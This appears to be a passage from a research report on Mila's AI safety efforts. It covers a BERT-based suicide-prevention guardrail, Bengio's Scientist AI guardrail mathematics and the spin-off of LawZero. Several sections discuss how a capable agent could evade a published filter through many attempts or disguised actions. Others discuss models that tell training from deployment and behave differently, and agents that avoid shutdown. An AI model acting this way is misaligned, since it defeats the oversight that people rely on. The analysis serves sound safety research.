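Catherine Régis, a Mila member at the Université de Montréal, has a more direct influence on Canadian research. She co-chairs the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), a federal body. CIFAR runs the programme, which brings together international experts on AI safety. Mila announced the appointment as "CAISI Co-Chair", although the role covers only the research programme, not the whole institute. A co-chair of a national programme can still help decide which questions researchers across the country take up, and that may matter more than one additional professor in Montréal.

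Mila created the AI Policy Fellowship itself, so the fellowship is better evidence of what the institute chose to do. It began in August 2025 with 13 fellows from universities, companies, government and civil society, who each spent six months on a project with Mila researchers. One project looked at who should be accountable when several AI agents interact, which is close to Bengio's worries about agents. Others covered AI in the courts and safer chatbots for young people's mental health, and the first policy note dealt with quantum technology. With CIFAR, Mila also advises public bodies and civil society groups on AI policy, and had helped more than 20 by late 2025. Mila's training in responsible AI reached far more people, with 9,677 taking part in its programmes and conferences in 2025. Mila's effort on everyday harms was much bigger than whatever it added on catastrophic risk.

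### Money for safety

Donors gave Mila nearly $2 million in 2024–25 to support Bengio's "global leadership in AI safety, public policy, and risk mitigation". If those are Canadian dollars and all arrived that year, they equal about 3.5 percent of Mila's income of C$57.2 million. Open Philanthropy's first grant to Bengio, Pineau and Precup was worth about C$750,000 a year, or 3.3 percent of Mila's income in 2020–21. So relative to Mila's income, this support for safety was hardly larger after 2023 than before. The comparison is rough because the earlier money went to research groups at two universities and may never have passed through Mila's accounts, and because the later donations also pay for policy work.

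Mila's accounts leave out about C$2.6 million that it spent on LawZero as a special project. If that sum and the matching income are added, and none of the donations went to LawZero, the identifiable money for Bengio's safety and policy work rises to at most C$4.6 million, just under 8 percent of the enlarged total. That would be a real increase, but about half of it belongs to LawZero, which has since become a much larger organisation outside Mila. Neither calculation includes the grants that professors such as Krueger hold through their universities.

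### What would settle the question

Mila divides its expenses into research, research support and computing, industry projects and training, administration, and depreciation. These categories don't show which research topics the money went to. A breakdown of research spending by topic for 2022 and 2025 would settle most of the argument, especially if it included professors' outside grants. It would have to separate catastrophic risk from other work that Mila calls safety, because otherwise spending on chatbots that treat distressed teenagers better could be counted as spending on preventing loss of control.

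Papers would be the next best evidence. Mila (2026) announced that its members had more than 90 papers accepted to the main conference of NeurIPS, one of the largest annual meetings in machine learning. They had more than 180 accepted in total at NeurIPS 2024 and two comparable conferences in 2025. A useful count would compare Mila's NeurIPS papers from 2022, the last before Bengio changed his position, with those from 2026. Two people would independently read every title and abstract and mark a paper only if it gave preventing loss of control or serious misuse as a main aim. They would list papers on general methods, such as interpretability, separately, because these could serve many purposes and would otherwise determine the result.

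At the rate of 1 to 3 percent that Bengio and colleagues estimated for the whole field, 90 papers would include about one to three on safety. Ten would be hard to explain by chance. But the whole field has paid more attention to safety since that estimate, so Mila's share would need to be compared with that of all NeurIPS papers or the Vector Institute's. Otherwise Mila might get credit for a change that happened everywhere. The count would also miss work like Régis's, since legal and policy scholars seldom publish at NeurIPS.

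Mila's researchers published 725 peer-reviewed articles in the year to late 2025, up from 547 in 2021–22. This total is a poor measure of how Mila's research changed, because the number of professors nearly doubled over the same period. Articles per professor fell from 5.4 to 3.7, perhaps because more of the new professors had loose ties to Mila or came from fields that publish less often.

Recruitment records would show what Mila's management intended, which papers cannot. The useful figures would be how many specialists in loss of control or misuse Mila approached, how many asked to join, and how many it turned down or lost to better-paid jobs at AI companies. If Mila hired only Krueger after a dozen attempts, that would suggest management wanted to change direction but could not find the people, whereas a single attempt would suggest it was content with hiring only him. The subjects of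 Mila's 474 scholarships would also help, because Mila awards them itself but can't tell tenured professors what to study.

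## The AI Safety Studio and the protection of chatbot users

Mila's AI Safety Studio works mainly on preventing suicide. Mila launched it on 10 October 2025, World Mental Health Day, with a first project to protect people, especially young people, who turn to chatbots when in distress. Mila (2025) described the danger as "the misuse of chatbots by users with psychological distress". Bengio uses "misuse" to mean using AI to harm others, which a teenager who confides in ChatGPT is not trying to do.

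### How the Studio chose its subject

Simona Gandrabur, the Studio's head, joined Mila in the summer of 2025. According to University Affairs' *Mila aims to make chatbots safer*, the institute set up three studios that summer, for safety, humanity and the climate, to turn academic research into practical tools. In BetaKit's *Mila researchers target “AI psychosis” amid concerns about chatbots’ mental health impact*, Gandrabur recalled proposing a switch from the existing research direction to studying chatbots that damage users' mental health. "I couldn't not work on this problem," she said. BetaKit did not report what the earlier direction was, so it is unclear whether the switch displaced work on catastrophic risk.

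OpenAI has estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users each week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) put this at more than 1.35 million people a week, if ChatGPT has the 900 million users OpenAI claims. The estimate does not measure how often the chatbot's replies make things worse.

Mila gave the Studio three priorities: guardrails, which it defined as independent controls outside the language model; "multi-turn benchmarking", which means testing how a chatbot or agent behaves over a long series of exchanges; and alignment. The last two could easily include loss of control. For example, Mila advertised for a senior developer to help the Studio build an open-source platform for measuring the security and robustness of AI agents. But the Studio's first public tool came from the guardrail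 work.

Mila paid for the project with money from what it called the Canadian Institute for Safe AI, presumably the Canadian AI Safety Institute, whose research programme Régis co-chairs. If so, federal AI safety money paid for protection against an everyday harm.

### The hackathon and the partnership with ROOST

From 16 to 23 March 2026, Mila ran a hackathon with the telecommunications company Bell, the computing company BUZZ HPC and Kids Help Phone, Canada's crisis line for young people. Mila's *Building Safer AI for Youth Mental Health* reports that 333 people took part in 80 teams and that the three winners shared $10,000. Their work was meant to inform a chatbot that Kids Help Phone was developing. One team used a language model to simulate young users, which produced sample conversations without exposing anyone's private messages.

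Lee, Chassé and colleagues, who finished outside the top three, did the same on a large scale in *Guardrail Design for the Kids Help Phone Virtual Assistant*. They simulated 10,199 conversations with the assistant and logged 1,128 failures. In nearly two-thirds of these, the assistant answered a French message in English. Other failures were more dangerous. When a simulated user wrote in French that they wanted to die, the assistant offered sympathy but neither assessed the risk nor gave a helpline. It also advised some simulated victims of abuse to try talking to an adult at home. The team chose the scenarios, so its counts don't show how often real users would encounter these failures.

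At the end of May, during a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris, Mila signed a partnership with Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a nonprofit founded in 2025 that publishes free safety software. Mila (2026) said that they would work first on young people's safety and later on violent extremism and detecting child sexual exploitation. Pisano used the occasion to argue that a few large companies should not settle the trade-offs of AI safety in private.

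### How the guardrail works

Mila and ROOST released a beta version of the Suicide Prevention Guardrail on 9 July 2026. It is a small classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. Its developers built it by further training (fine-tuning) BERT, a type of language model suited to analysing text, for this one task.

Suppose a teenager tells a homework chatbot late at night that nobody would miss her. The chatbot's language model drafts a reply, and before it appears on her screen, the guardrail scores how likely it is to encourage suicide or give instructions for it. If the score is above a threshold chosen by the chatbot's developer, the guardrail raises a flag, and the developer's software can block the reply, change it or show a helpline number instead. Otherwise, the reply goes through. Gandrabur explained in an interview carried by L'Écho de Laval (2026) that the aim is to stop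 dangerous replies from reaching the person.

The guardrail processes only the chatbot's reply, not the teenager's message or anything either side wrote earlier. One advantage is that it should work as well on the thousandth reply as on the first. Developers usually control a chatbot through standing instructions and fine-tuning, and University Affairs reports that these controls tend to erode over long use. The guardrail is also small enough to run on an ordinary computer processor, so a company with little money could add it to its chatbot.

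Developers might soon need a guardrail like the one from Mila and ROOST. Global News' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* describes a federal bill, C-34, that would require crisis protocols for chatbots in cases of self-harm or suicide. When Mila and ROOST released the guardrail, neither named a chatbot company that had adopted it.

### Training data and test results

Mila used a language model, guided by written rules, to generate the training examples, and published the prompts so that others could reproduce the data or adapt it to another language. Real examples are hard to find. In a post on building a guardrail for young people, Lompo (2026) explained that existing public datasets dealt mostly with adults, used clinical language or covered too few warning signs.

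ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* reports an F1 score of 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples held out from training. F1 combines recall, the share of harmful replies that the classifier catches, with precision, the share of its flags that are correct. On a smaller set of handwritten indirect and coded cases, recall was about 0.89, so the guardrail missed roughly one in nine. ROOST also reports that the guardrail had consistently better recall on suicide assistance than general-purpose guardrails, but doesn't give the margin.

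The second result is the better guide because the first test used examples from the same generator as the training data, which made it fairly easy. Lee and colleagues' own tool, which detects crises in whole conversations, had a best F1 of 0.906, but a version tested on conversations unlike its training data reached only 0.720. ROOST itself says that the guardrail's data still needs checking against what real chatbots write.

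The other main limit is reading replies one at a time. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, Kristie Carrier alleges that ChatGPT echoed her daughter Alice's distrust of helplines, saying they could "feel downright dangerous". Alice died in Montréal in July 2025, more than a year after she first told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts. No court has tested the allegations. A reply like the one she describes doesn't encourage suicide or give instructions for it, and its danger depends on who is reading it and what she has already said. Gandrabur told BetaKit that her team's biggest challenge was the lack of real data on how conversations drift towards psychosis, often over months.

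*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports new research finding that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently do not refer users to help. Mila (2026) said the guardrail would help flag replies that fail to handle a young person's risk with care, but ROOST describes a narrower tool that detects only encouragement and instructions. That tool would probably not flag a kind reply that leaves out a helpline number.

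### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold catches more harmful replies but also flags more harmless ones. For example, a chatbot might have a million weekly users who each receive 20 replies, or 20 million replies in all. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15 percent, 1,500 of these users would show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If one in ten of them received one harmful reply, there would be 150 harmful replies. The detection rates in the table are also invented, though the middle row is close to the recall of 0.89 that ROOST measured.

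| Threshold | Share of harmful replies caught | Harmful replies caught | Harmful replies missed | Share of safe replies flagged | Safe replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70% | 105 | 45 | 0.01% | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 135 | 15 | 0.1% | 20,000 |
| 0.2 | 98% | 147 | 3 | 1% | 200,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 30 more harmful replies but adds 18,000 false alarms, or 600 for each extra catch. Lowering it again to 0.2 catches another 12, with 15,000 more false alarms for each. Whether that is too many depends on what happens after a flag. If the chatbot merely adds a helpline number, the average user sees an unnecessary one about every five weeks, which seems tolerable. If a person has to read every flagged reply, 200,000 a week is impossible for most companies. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes a related system that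 alerts parents when a teenager's chat suggests a risk of suicide. Meta accepts some false alarms by erring on the side of alerting parents in ambiguous cases, but for now its reviewers check every flagged chat first.

The example also shows that an F1 of 0.99 does not guarantee that most flags will be correct. If half of ROOST's 1,200 test examples were harmful, that score could mean six misses and six false alarms. Six false alarms in 600 safe examples is a rate of 1 percent, the same as in the bottom row. At that rate, fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct in real use, because harmful replies are so rare.

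A threshold is only useful if a classifier's scores are spread out. One classifier that Lee and colleagues trained flagged nothing at a threshold of 0.50 and everything at 0.35. Mila planned to review its own project after a year, measuring correct detections and false positives. Results from a working chatbot would be far more informative than either test ROOST has reported.

### Does this help prevent catastrophe?

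The method is easiest to apply to preventing misuse. Instructions for making a pathogen are dangerous in themselves, as suicide instructions are, so a developer could train a similar filter to block them. But generating thousands of realistic examples would create the material the filter is supposed to block, and nobody could responsibly publish the prompts as Mila did. An attacker could also split the request into many innocent-looking questions, which a filter that reads one reply at a time would miss.

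A guardrail is at least well placed to address loss of control, because it is separate from the model it checks and acts before the output has any effect. A paper listed by Mila proposes the same kind of guardrail for AI agents, which would estimate the probability of harm and reject dangerous actions. Bengio's Scientist AI is meant to do this, among other things. The arithmetic of thresholds also applies here, but catastrophic actions would be much rarer than harmful replies, and missing one could be disastrous.

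The Studio's work on evaluation may carry over to AI agents better than its filter. Long conversations can gradually go wrong, much as agents can do damage through a series of harmless-looking steps, so tests for one could help with the other. The causes may overlap too. Gandrabur blames some of the harm to chatbot users on companies training models to keep people engaged, which makes the models flatter them and confirm their beliefs. Bengio traces cheating by agents partly to training that rewards answers human raters like. Research that reduced the harm to users might also reduce cheating by agents.

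But the guardrail's test results apply only when nothing is trying to get past it. A chatbot that gives a distressed teenager a harmful reply usually isn't hiding it, whereas a capable agent pursuing a forbidden task might look for a version of the action that the filter allows. Suppose each attempt had an 11 percent chance of slipping through, about the miss rate for ROOST's coded cases. Twenty independent attempts would give about a 90 percent chance that at least one succeeded. Real attempts would not be independent, because a filter that stops one wording will probably stop similar ones, but a capable agent could also learn from each failure. Open publication makes evasion easier, since anyone can download the guardrail and practise on it in private. Mila acknowledges that users already test boundaries and speak in code, so a capable agent would differ from them in degree, though by a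 large margin.

Agents also act through code and network requests, where harm is harder to recognise than in a sentence. Clinicians know what encouragement to suicide looks like and can correct bad training examples, but nobody has a comparable collection of examples of how an AI might escape human control. On present evidence, the guardrail would add little protection against the systems that worry Bengio most, although the Studio's tests could be useful if it extends them to agents.

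An experiment could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers would record agents in a closed test environment, where some take harmful actions such as copying confidential data, and train a small classifier on synthetic examples of such actions, as the Studio did with replies. They would set its threshold so that it wrongly blocked one safe action in a thousand, then measure the share of harmful actions it caught. They would repeat the test with agents trained to complete their tasks despite the filter and allowed many attempts. If the share fell only from 90 to 85 percent, the Studio's method would contribute meaningfully to preventing loss of control. A fall to 20 percent would mean that the filter stopped few agents other than careless ones. The tests would need to include kinds of harm missing from the training data, and the researchers would have to ensure that the agents could not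 recognise the test, a problem Krueger is studying.

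## Scientist AI, the research programme begun in Bengio's group

Scientist AI is Bengio's proposal for a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and pursues no goals of its own. It could also serve as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm. The Studio's guardrail classifies the wording of a reply, whereas this one would have to predict an action's effects in the world. Bengio first suggested systems of this kind in May 2023. He and his co-authors published the mathematics of the guardrail in 2024, a plan for the whole system in 2025, and a more detailed design with a formal argument for its safety in July 2026.

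### Weighing theories against data

The programme is based on Bayesian inference, a method for deciding how much to believe each of several competing theories. Each theory starts with a weight, its prior probability. When data arrive, the method multiplies each weight by the probability of those data under that theory, then rescales the weights to add up to 1, which gives the posterior probabilities.

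Suppose that a company asks an AI agent to free up disk space, and the agent proposes deleting a folder of old backups. The folder may hold only duplicates, it may also hold a few files that exist nowhere else, or it may be the only surviving copy of the customers' records. Each theory starts with a weight of one third. The server's logs then turn out to be 35 times as probable under the duplicates theory as under the only-copy theory, and 14 times as probable under the few-files theory as under the only-copy theory. The posterior weights are therefore 0.70 for duplicates, 0.28 for a few unique files and 0.02 for the only copy. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

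Three theories are easy to weigh, but realistic problems have far too many possible theories to list. For ten variables, there are more than four billion billion possible diagrams of which ones cause which others.

Bengio's group at Mila had been working on this difficulty before 2023 with generative flow networks, which build an object piece by piece, for example a causal diagram one arrow at a time. Researchers train the network to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to a score they have chosen. If a diagram's score is its prior multiplied by the probability it gives to the data, the network produces diagrams in proportion to their posterior probabilities, without anyone having to list them all. Tristan Deleu, Bengio and five co-authors published a version for causal diagrams in 2022.

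A program that searched for the single best theory would report that the backup folder holds duplicates. A well-trained generative flow network would produce that theory about 70% of the time and the theory that the folder holds the only copy about 2% of the time, so its output would still include the unlikely but alarming possibility. Guillaume Lajoie, who co-wrote the Noema essay and disagreed with Bengio about extinction, was also his co-author on a 2024 paper about this kind of inference in language models.

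### A scientist without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides Scientist AI into two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the data. An inference machine takes a question, works out the answer under each theory and takes a weighted average of the results. If asked whether a drug will lower blood pressure, the system would give a probability and explain it, and a user could ask it to justify each step. Its training would not reward it for pleasing the user or for anything that happened after it answered.

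Bengio founded LawZero to develop Scientist AI. In a non-technical overview listed by LawZero, he and four co-authors describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning what a system can do. They want a system with high intelligence, few affordances and no goals.

Even a system that only makes forecasts can change the world if people read them. A forecast that one candidate will win an election may persuade voters to stay at home, which could make the forecast true. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues proposed asking Scientist AI about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence. They also proposed training it without reinforcement learning, on an objective that does not depend on its interactions with the real world.

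Bengio and his colleagues claimed that Scientist AI would become both safer and more accurate with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computing should bring the system closer to it. They cited experiments in which current models, by contrast, became more prone to deception when trained with more computing power. They hoped to use Scientist AI to speed up research in fields such as medicine, to check the actions of agents, and eventually to help build superintelligent AI more safely.

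### The worst plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, began the guardrail's mathematics by imagining a committee of wise people whose theories differ but fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, that member may be outvoted. Always following the most pessimistic member would be safe, but then even the wildest theory could block an action. They looked for a rule between these two, which would heed a pessimistic theory only if it was plausible enough.

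In the backup case, harm means the permanent loss of customers' records, and the company blocks any action with more than a 2 percent chance of harm.

| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only duplicates | 0.70 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| A few unique files | 0.28 | 1% | 0.28% |
| The only copy | 0.02 | 60% | 1.20% |
| Average | | | 1.55% |

A guardrail that used the average would let the agent delete the folder, because 1.55 percent is under the limit. Bengio and colleagues' simpler rule is to find the theory with the largest product in the last column and use that theory's own chance of harm. Here that is the only-copy theory, so the guardrail would use 60 percent and block the deletion.

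They proved that, given enough data, this rule's estimate of the chance of harm is at least as high as the true one. The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source, in which case the true theory eventually gains the largest weight. The theory the rule picks has a weight no larger than the true theory's, but its weight multiplied by its chance of harm is at least as large, so its chance of harm must be at least as large too. The proof does not show how much data is needed.

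An agent's data are not independent, because each action affects what it observes next. For this case Bengio and colleagues ranked the theories by weight and kept each one whose weight was at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest chance of harm among the theories it has kept. Their main bound, slightly simplified, is:

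If α < δ × (prior of the true theory), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment,

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm among the theories kept.

The bound holds because, with probability at least 1 − δ, unlucky data never push the true theory's weight below δ times its prior. That limit is more than α, and all the weights together never exceed 1, so in that case the true theory always stays on the list.

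In the backup case, the guardrail keeps the only-copy theory if α is 0.02 or less. At α = 0.05, it would drop that theory, take 1 percent as the highest remaining chance of harm, and allow the deletion. A company that wanted 95 percent confidence in the bound would set δ at 0.05. Because each theory had a prior of one third, α would then have to be below 0.0167, and the guardrail would block the deletion. A company that accepted 85 percent confidence could set α at 0.04, and the guardrail would allow the deletion.

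The guarantee depends on three conditions that are hard to meet in practice. The true theory must be on the list from the start with a weight above zero, the system must compute the weights accurately, and someone must have defined harm so that the data can provide evidence about it. Bengio and colleagues also considered tampering with the records. A theory that predicts real losses and one that predicts recorded losses fit the same data until someone alters the records, so accurate records cannot favour the first. If α is small enough, the guardrail keeps both theories. If tampering counts as harm under the theory about real losses, the system can then try to prevent the first attempt.

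### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had a random set of up to ten features, and a hidden rule determined which features paid. An arm's average reward was the number of paying features it had, with random noise added to each payout. The agent knew every arm's features and had at most 25 rounds to learn the hidden rule from its rewards. If any payout exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the game ended. The most profitable arms were therefore the most dangerous, as a company's most profitable action may be.

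They ran 10,000 games for each setting. The averaging guardrail prevented every explosion when the limit on harm was low, but allowed many when the limit was higher. The rule that picks the largest product blocked so many actions that the agent earned little. The α rule blocked almost everything when α was near zero, but when α was near 1 it blocked few actions and explosions were common. At values in between, it performed about as well as the averaging guardrail, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer.

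In these results, the settings that let the agent work gave no useful guarantee. With ten features there are 1,024 possible hidden rules, so a 95 percent guarantee needs α below about 0.00005, a range where the agent can hardly do anything. At large values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50 percent chance of causing an explosion. The bound was still looser than necessary, since at the larger values of α the guardrail overestimated the true risk much more often than the theory required, mostly for the less dangerous actions.

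The test also showed how quickly risks add up. Even a guardrail given the true hidden rule allowed many explosions when the limit was 10 percent per action. An agent that took a 10 percent risk on each of 25 actions would have a 93 percent chance of at least one explosion. At the 2 percent limit of the backup example, the chance would still be 40 percent. If the potential harm were a catastrophe, the limit per action would have to be far lower.

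The experimental work that LawZero lists beside its papers on Scientist AI is about ordinary language models. In 2026 Fornasiere, Bengio and colleagues switched off part of the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models, or added random noise to it, while the models read one sentence. The models, which had 8 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), could all easily identify the affected sentence when asked, often with perfect accuracy. Developers also switch off some activity during training, so a model that notices this might be able to tell training from real use and behave differently in each. This result supports the motive for the programme but does not test whether Scientist AI would work. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under construction.

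### The design of 2026

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current design. In 2025, 12 of the 13 authors gave Mila as an affiliation, but in 2026 only three of the 16 did, while ten listed LawZero.

In the Scientist AI design, developers would label a record in the training data as fact only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven result. Everything else would be recorded as a claim, with its source and date. A statement by the Flat Earth Society that the Earth is accelerating upwards would enter the data as the fact that the society published it. A neural network called the Predictor would then learn to estimate whether such claims are true by working out what best explains all the records together. This is meant to stop it from imitating the people in its data. If a person wrote that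 they would do anything to avoid dying, the Predictor would treat that as evidence about the person.

A second network, the Explainer, would suggest statements that might help answer a question, and the Predictor would estimate how likely each one was. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose a proof sketch. The system would repeat this with several sets of statements and average the results. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues had warned that complete theories of the world would be too large to search, and the Explainer would replace them with a few relevant statements.

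The Scaffold, ordinary code around the Predictor, would decide whether to release an answer. It would withhold the answer if releasing it raised the odds of a specified harm too much. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that they would, but also a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the Scaffold withholds the prediction even though it is honest.

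This guardrail again averages over theories, although the 2024 paper had shown how an average can hide a plausible disaster. Comparing odds partly corrects for this. If leaving the backup folder alone carried a 0.1 percent risk, deleting it would raise the odds of harm nearly 16 times, which a strict threshold would catch even though the average risk is under 2 percent. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where withholding one is risky, as it could be in a medical emergency, need a separate analysis.

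### Why it might stay honest

Training a system to be accurate does not guarantee that it will stay neutral. Bengio and colleagues imagine a counter that moves one step left or right at a time. The system announces a probability that the next step will be to the right, and if that probability is between a quarter and three quarters, it becomes the true chance. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so the system could steer the counter to +10 without ever making an inaccurate prediction.

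Their remedy, consequence-invariance, forbids any training signal that depends on what a prediction brings about. Mathematically, they swap possible futures that were equally likely beforehand and require training to treat the swapped versions alike. In the counter example, a Predictor that satisfied this condition would have to pull as hard at −5 as at +5, in the opposite direction. It could not steer towards +10 from every position, but it could still steer towards zero, the point where the two halves mirror each other. The protection therefore depends on how symmetrical the possible outcomes are, a limit that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

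They also proved a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set amount despite the guardrail:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained networks with about the same level of error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

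The proof takes a few lines, and the hard part is showing that R and C are small. For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 1 in 10 to the power of 20,000. They call the figure illustrative and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the figure is so small because the errors are treated as independent. A single mistaken belief, for instance that flattery cannot hurt anyone, could cause all 10,000 errors, and the share might then be closer to 1 in 100.

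For C, they argue that training should not favour dangerous Predictors if it never rewards consequences. That is plausible but unproven, and they concede that neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors at the same level of error would disprove a claim that R is small, but failing to find any would not prove it.

The bound also would not reveal everything a Predictor had learned, because the Predictor's internal calculations might contain knowledge that never appears in its answers. Bengio and colleagues expect the Explainer to state whatever the system can put into words, but accept that this solves only part of the problem. They argue that a hidden goal would still have to show up as a long series of coordinated errors, so this argument also depends on R being small.

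### Computing power and missing theories

No computer can perform exact Bayesian inference over a realistic set of theories. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues proposed approximating it with methods such as generative flow networks, which do the heavy computation during training, but they listed the effect of approximation errors as an open problem. An agent might learn to find actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates. In 2026 they suggested wider safety margins and withholding answers in doubtful cases. This would reduce the danger if the system correctly identified those cases.

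The cost could be very high. In an interview relayed by TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He hoped to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. The 2026 design would not save money by starting the Predictor from an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to match ordinary models trained with the same data and computing power, but they have not tested this. They also have no finished algorithm for labelling the enormous amount of text it would be trained on.

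Missing theories are a different problem, because more computing can't give weight to a theory that isn't on the list. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues answered that their list includes every theory that can be written as a computer program, with shorter programs given more weight. This makes it likely that the list contains the truth, but it makes the 2024 bound almost useless. If the weight halves with each extra bit, a true theory that takes 100 bits to write starts with a weight of less than 1 in 10³⁰. For 95 percent confidence, α would have to be about 20 times smaller than that weight. The guardrail would then keep so many far-fetched theories that hardly any action would pass.

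Bengio and colleagues recognised in 2024 that the agent could be too cautious, and suggested that it might learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. The 2026 design averages across theories, which avoids most of the overcaution but gives up protection in cases where a plausible minority theory is right. On present evidence, they have not found a rule that is both useful and guaranteed to be safe.

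### Agents, with and without Scientist AI

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) criticizes the guardrail more directly. Its theorems imply that a filter weaker than the agent it protects cannot reliably block every harmful prompt. For example, an attacker might hide a request in a puzzle that the agent has enough computing power to solve but the filter does not. If the filter is as capable as the agent, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent. The paper also questions a proposal to have one Scientist AI check experiments suggested by another, since a trustworthy system should not need a check.

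The toxin example answers the last point, because a system can be honest and still give a dangerous answer. The objection about prompts is less serious for a guardrail that checks actions, since deleting a database does the same damage however the request was worded. A capable agent could disguise its actions too, though. The proposal keeps the agent because Bengio and colleagues offered the guardrail in 2025 for the case in which society builds such agents despite the risks. Judging an action can also be easier than thinking of it. Finding a flaw in a bank's software may take great skill, but seeing that exploiting it would harm the bank takes much less.

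A harder objection is that anyone could turn an honest predictor into an agent. A programmer could ask it how much each of 100 possible actions would raise a company's profits, carry out the most profitable one, and repeat. The goal would be visible in the code, which is better than a goal that emerged unnoticed during training, but the agent could still do harm the programmer never intended. If avoiding shutdown raised profits, the predictor would accurately give that action a high score. Preventing it would then depend on the guardrail, which the programmer might have removed.

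Bengio and colleagues do not claim to have solved this. They want any agency to be confined to code that people can inspect, and their safety bound covers only the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse or larger agentic systems built on top of the Predictor, which LawZero is now working on. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio accepts that even a safe method could be misused, and wants strong governance alongside it.

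Bengio also acknowledged that most leading laboratories are still betting on agents, because they expect immediate profits and lower costs. These companies may be more willing to buy a guardrail than a replacement for their agents. But if the guardrail blocked many harmless actions, customers would choose a competitor without one, and the slot machine experiment suggests that avoiding such errors will be difficult. He told his interviewer that he was increasingly confident of success within a reasonable time, but companies are already deploying the agents that his system is meant to check.

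## Why the largest safety project became a separate organisation

Bengio and his colleagues began Scientist AI at Mila, but he is now building it at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched on 3 June 2025. In the launch announcement (LawZero, 2025), he called the organisation the result of the scientific direction he took in 2023. The work had therefore gone on inside Mila for about two years, and Mila also spent C$2.6 million on LawZero as a special project.

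### A new director and a launch

Bengio first gave up his post as Mila's scientific director. According to HEC Montréal's *Laurent Charlin appointed Mila's interim scientific director* (2025), a notice of 28 March, he became scientific adviser to spend more time on AI safety research and international governance. The notice does not mention LawZero, which he launched less than ten weeks later. Hemmadi (2025), in *Mila picks former Google Brain Montreal head as new scientific director*, wrote that he had stepped down to launch LawZero. The two explanations are compatible, since he would do the research at LawZero.

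Charlin's task was to keep research running until Mila found a permanent director. He had sat on its scientific council since 2017 and works on Bayesian statistics and recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. When Larochelle took over that September, he told BetaKit that his priorities were to maintain Mila's "high calibre of research", help professors and students commercialise their work, and support new start-ups, and he did not list catastrophic risk among them (BetaKit's *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director*).

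Bengio stayed on as Mila's adviser and kept his professorship at the Université de Montréal, so he can presumably still supervise students there. Mila took credit in its impact report for "leading the launch of LawZero in Canada".

### What Mila provides

LawZero called Mila its "operating partner" at the launch and again that August, but did not explain the phrase. It could mean that Mila ran the payroll and accounts for a new organisation with no administration of its own, lent it offices and processors, or both. By September 2026, LawZero described itself only as "initially incubated at Mila" (LawZero, 2026). The arrangement may have ended, or LawZero may have shortened its standard description.

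LawZero now almost certainly employs its own staff. Its advertisement for a legal adviser, online by June 2026, offered its own benefits, including 20 days' holiday and a pension contribution of 4 percent of salary. The adviser would draft LawZero's employment contracts and help manage its intellectual property. LawZero's *Team* page lists vice-presidents for talent, legal affairs, operations and communications, jobs that a project inside Mila could have left to the institute. It is less clear who employed the first researchers, but Mila's spending on the special project suggests that the institute paid at least some of them before the launch.

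LawZero and Mila are both in the Mile-Ex district, according to LawZero's advertisement and Mila's *Careers*, so their researchers can easily meet. It is unclear whether the two organisations share a building or whether LawZero has used Mila's computers. LawZero plans to set up its own computers in Canada with Hypertec and 5C, the two companies behind Mila's planned campus in LaSalle.

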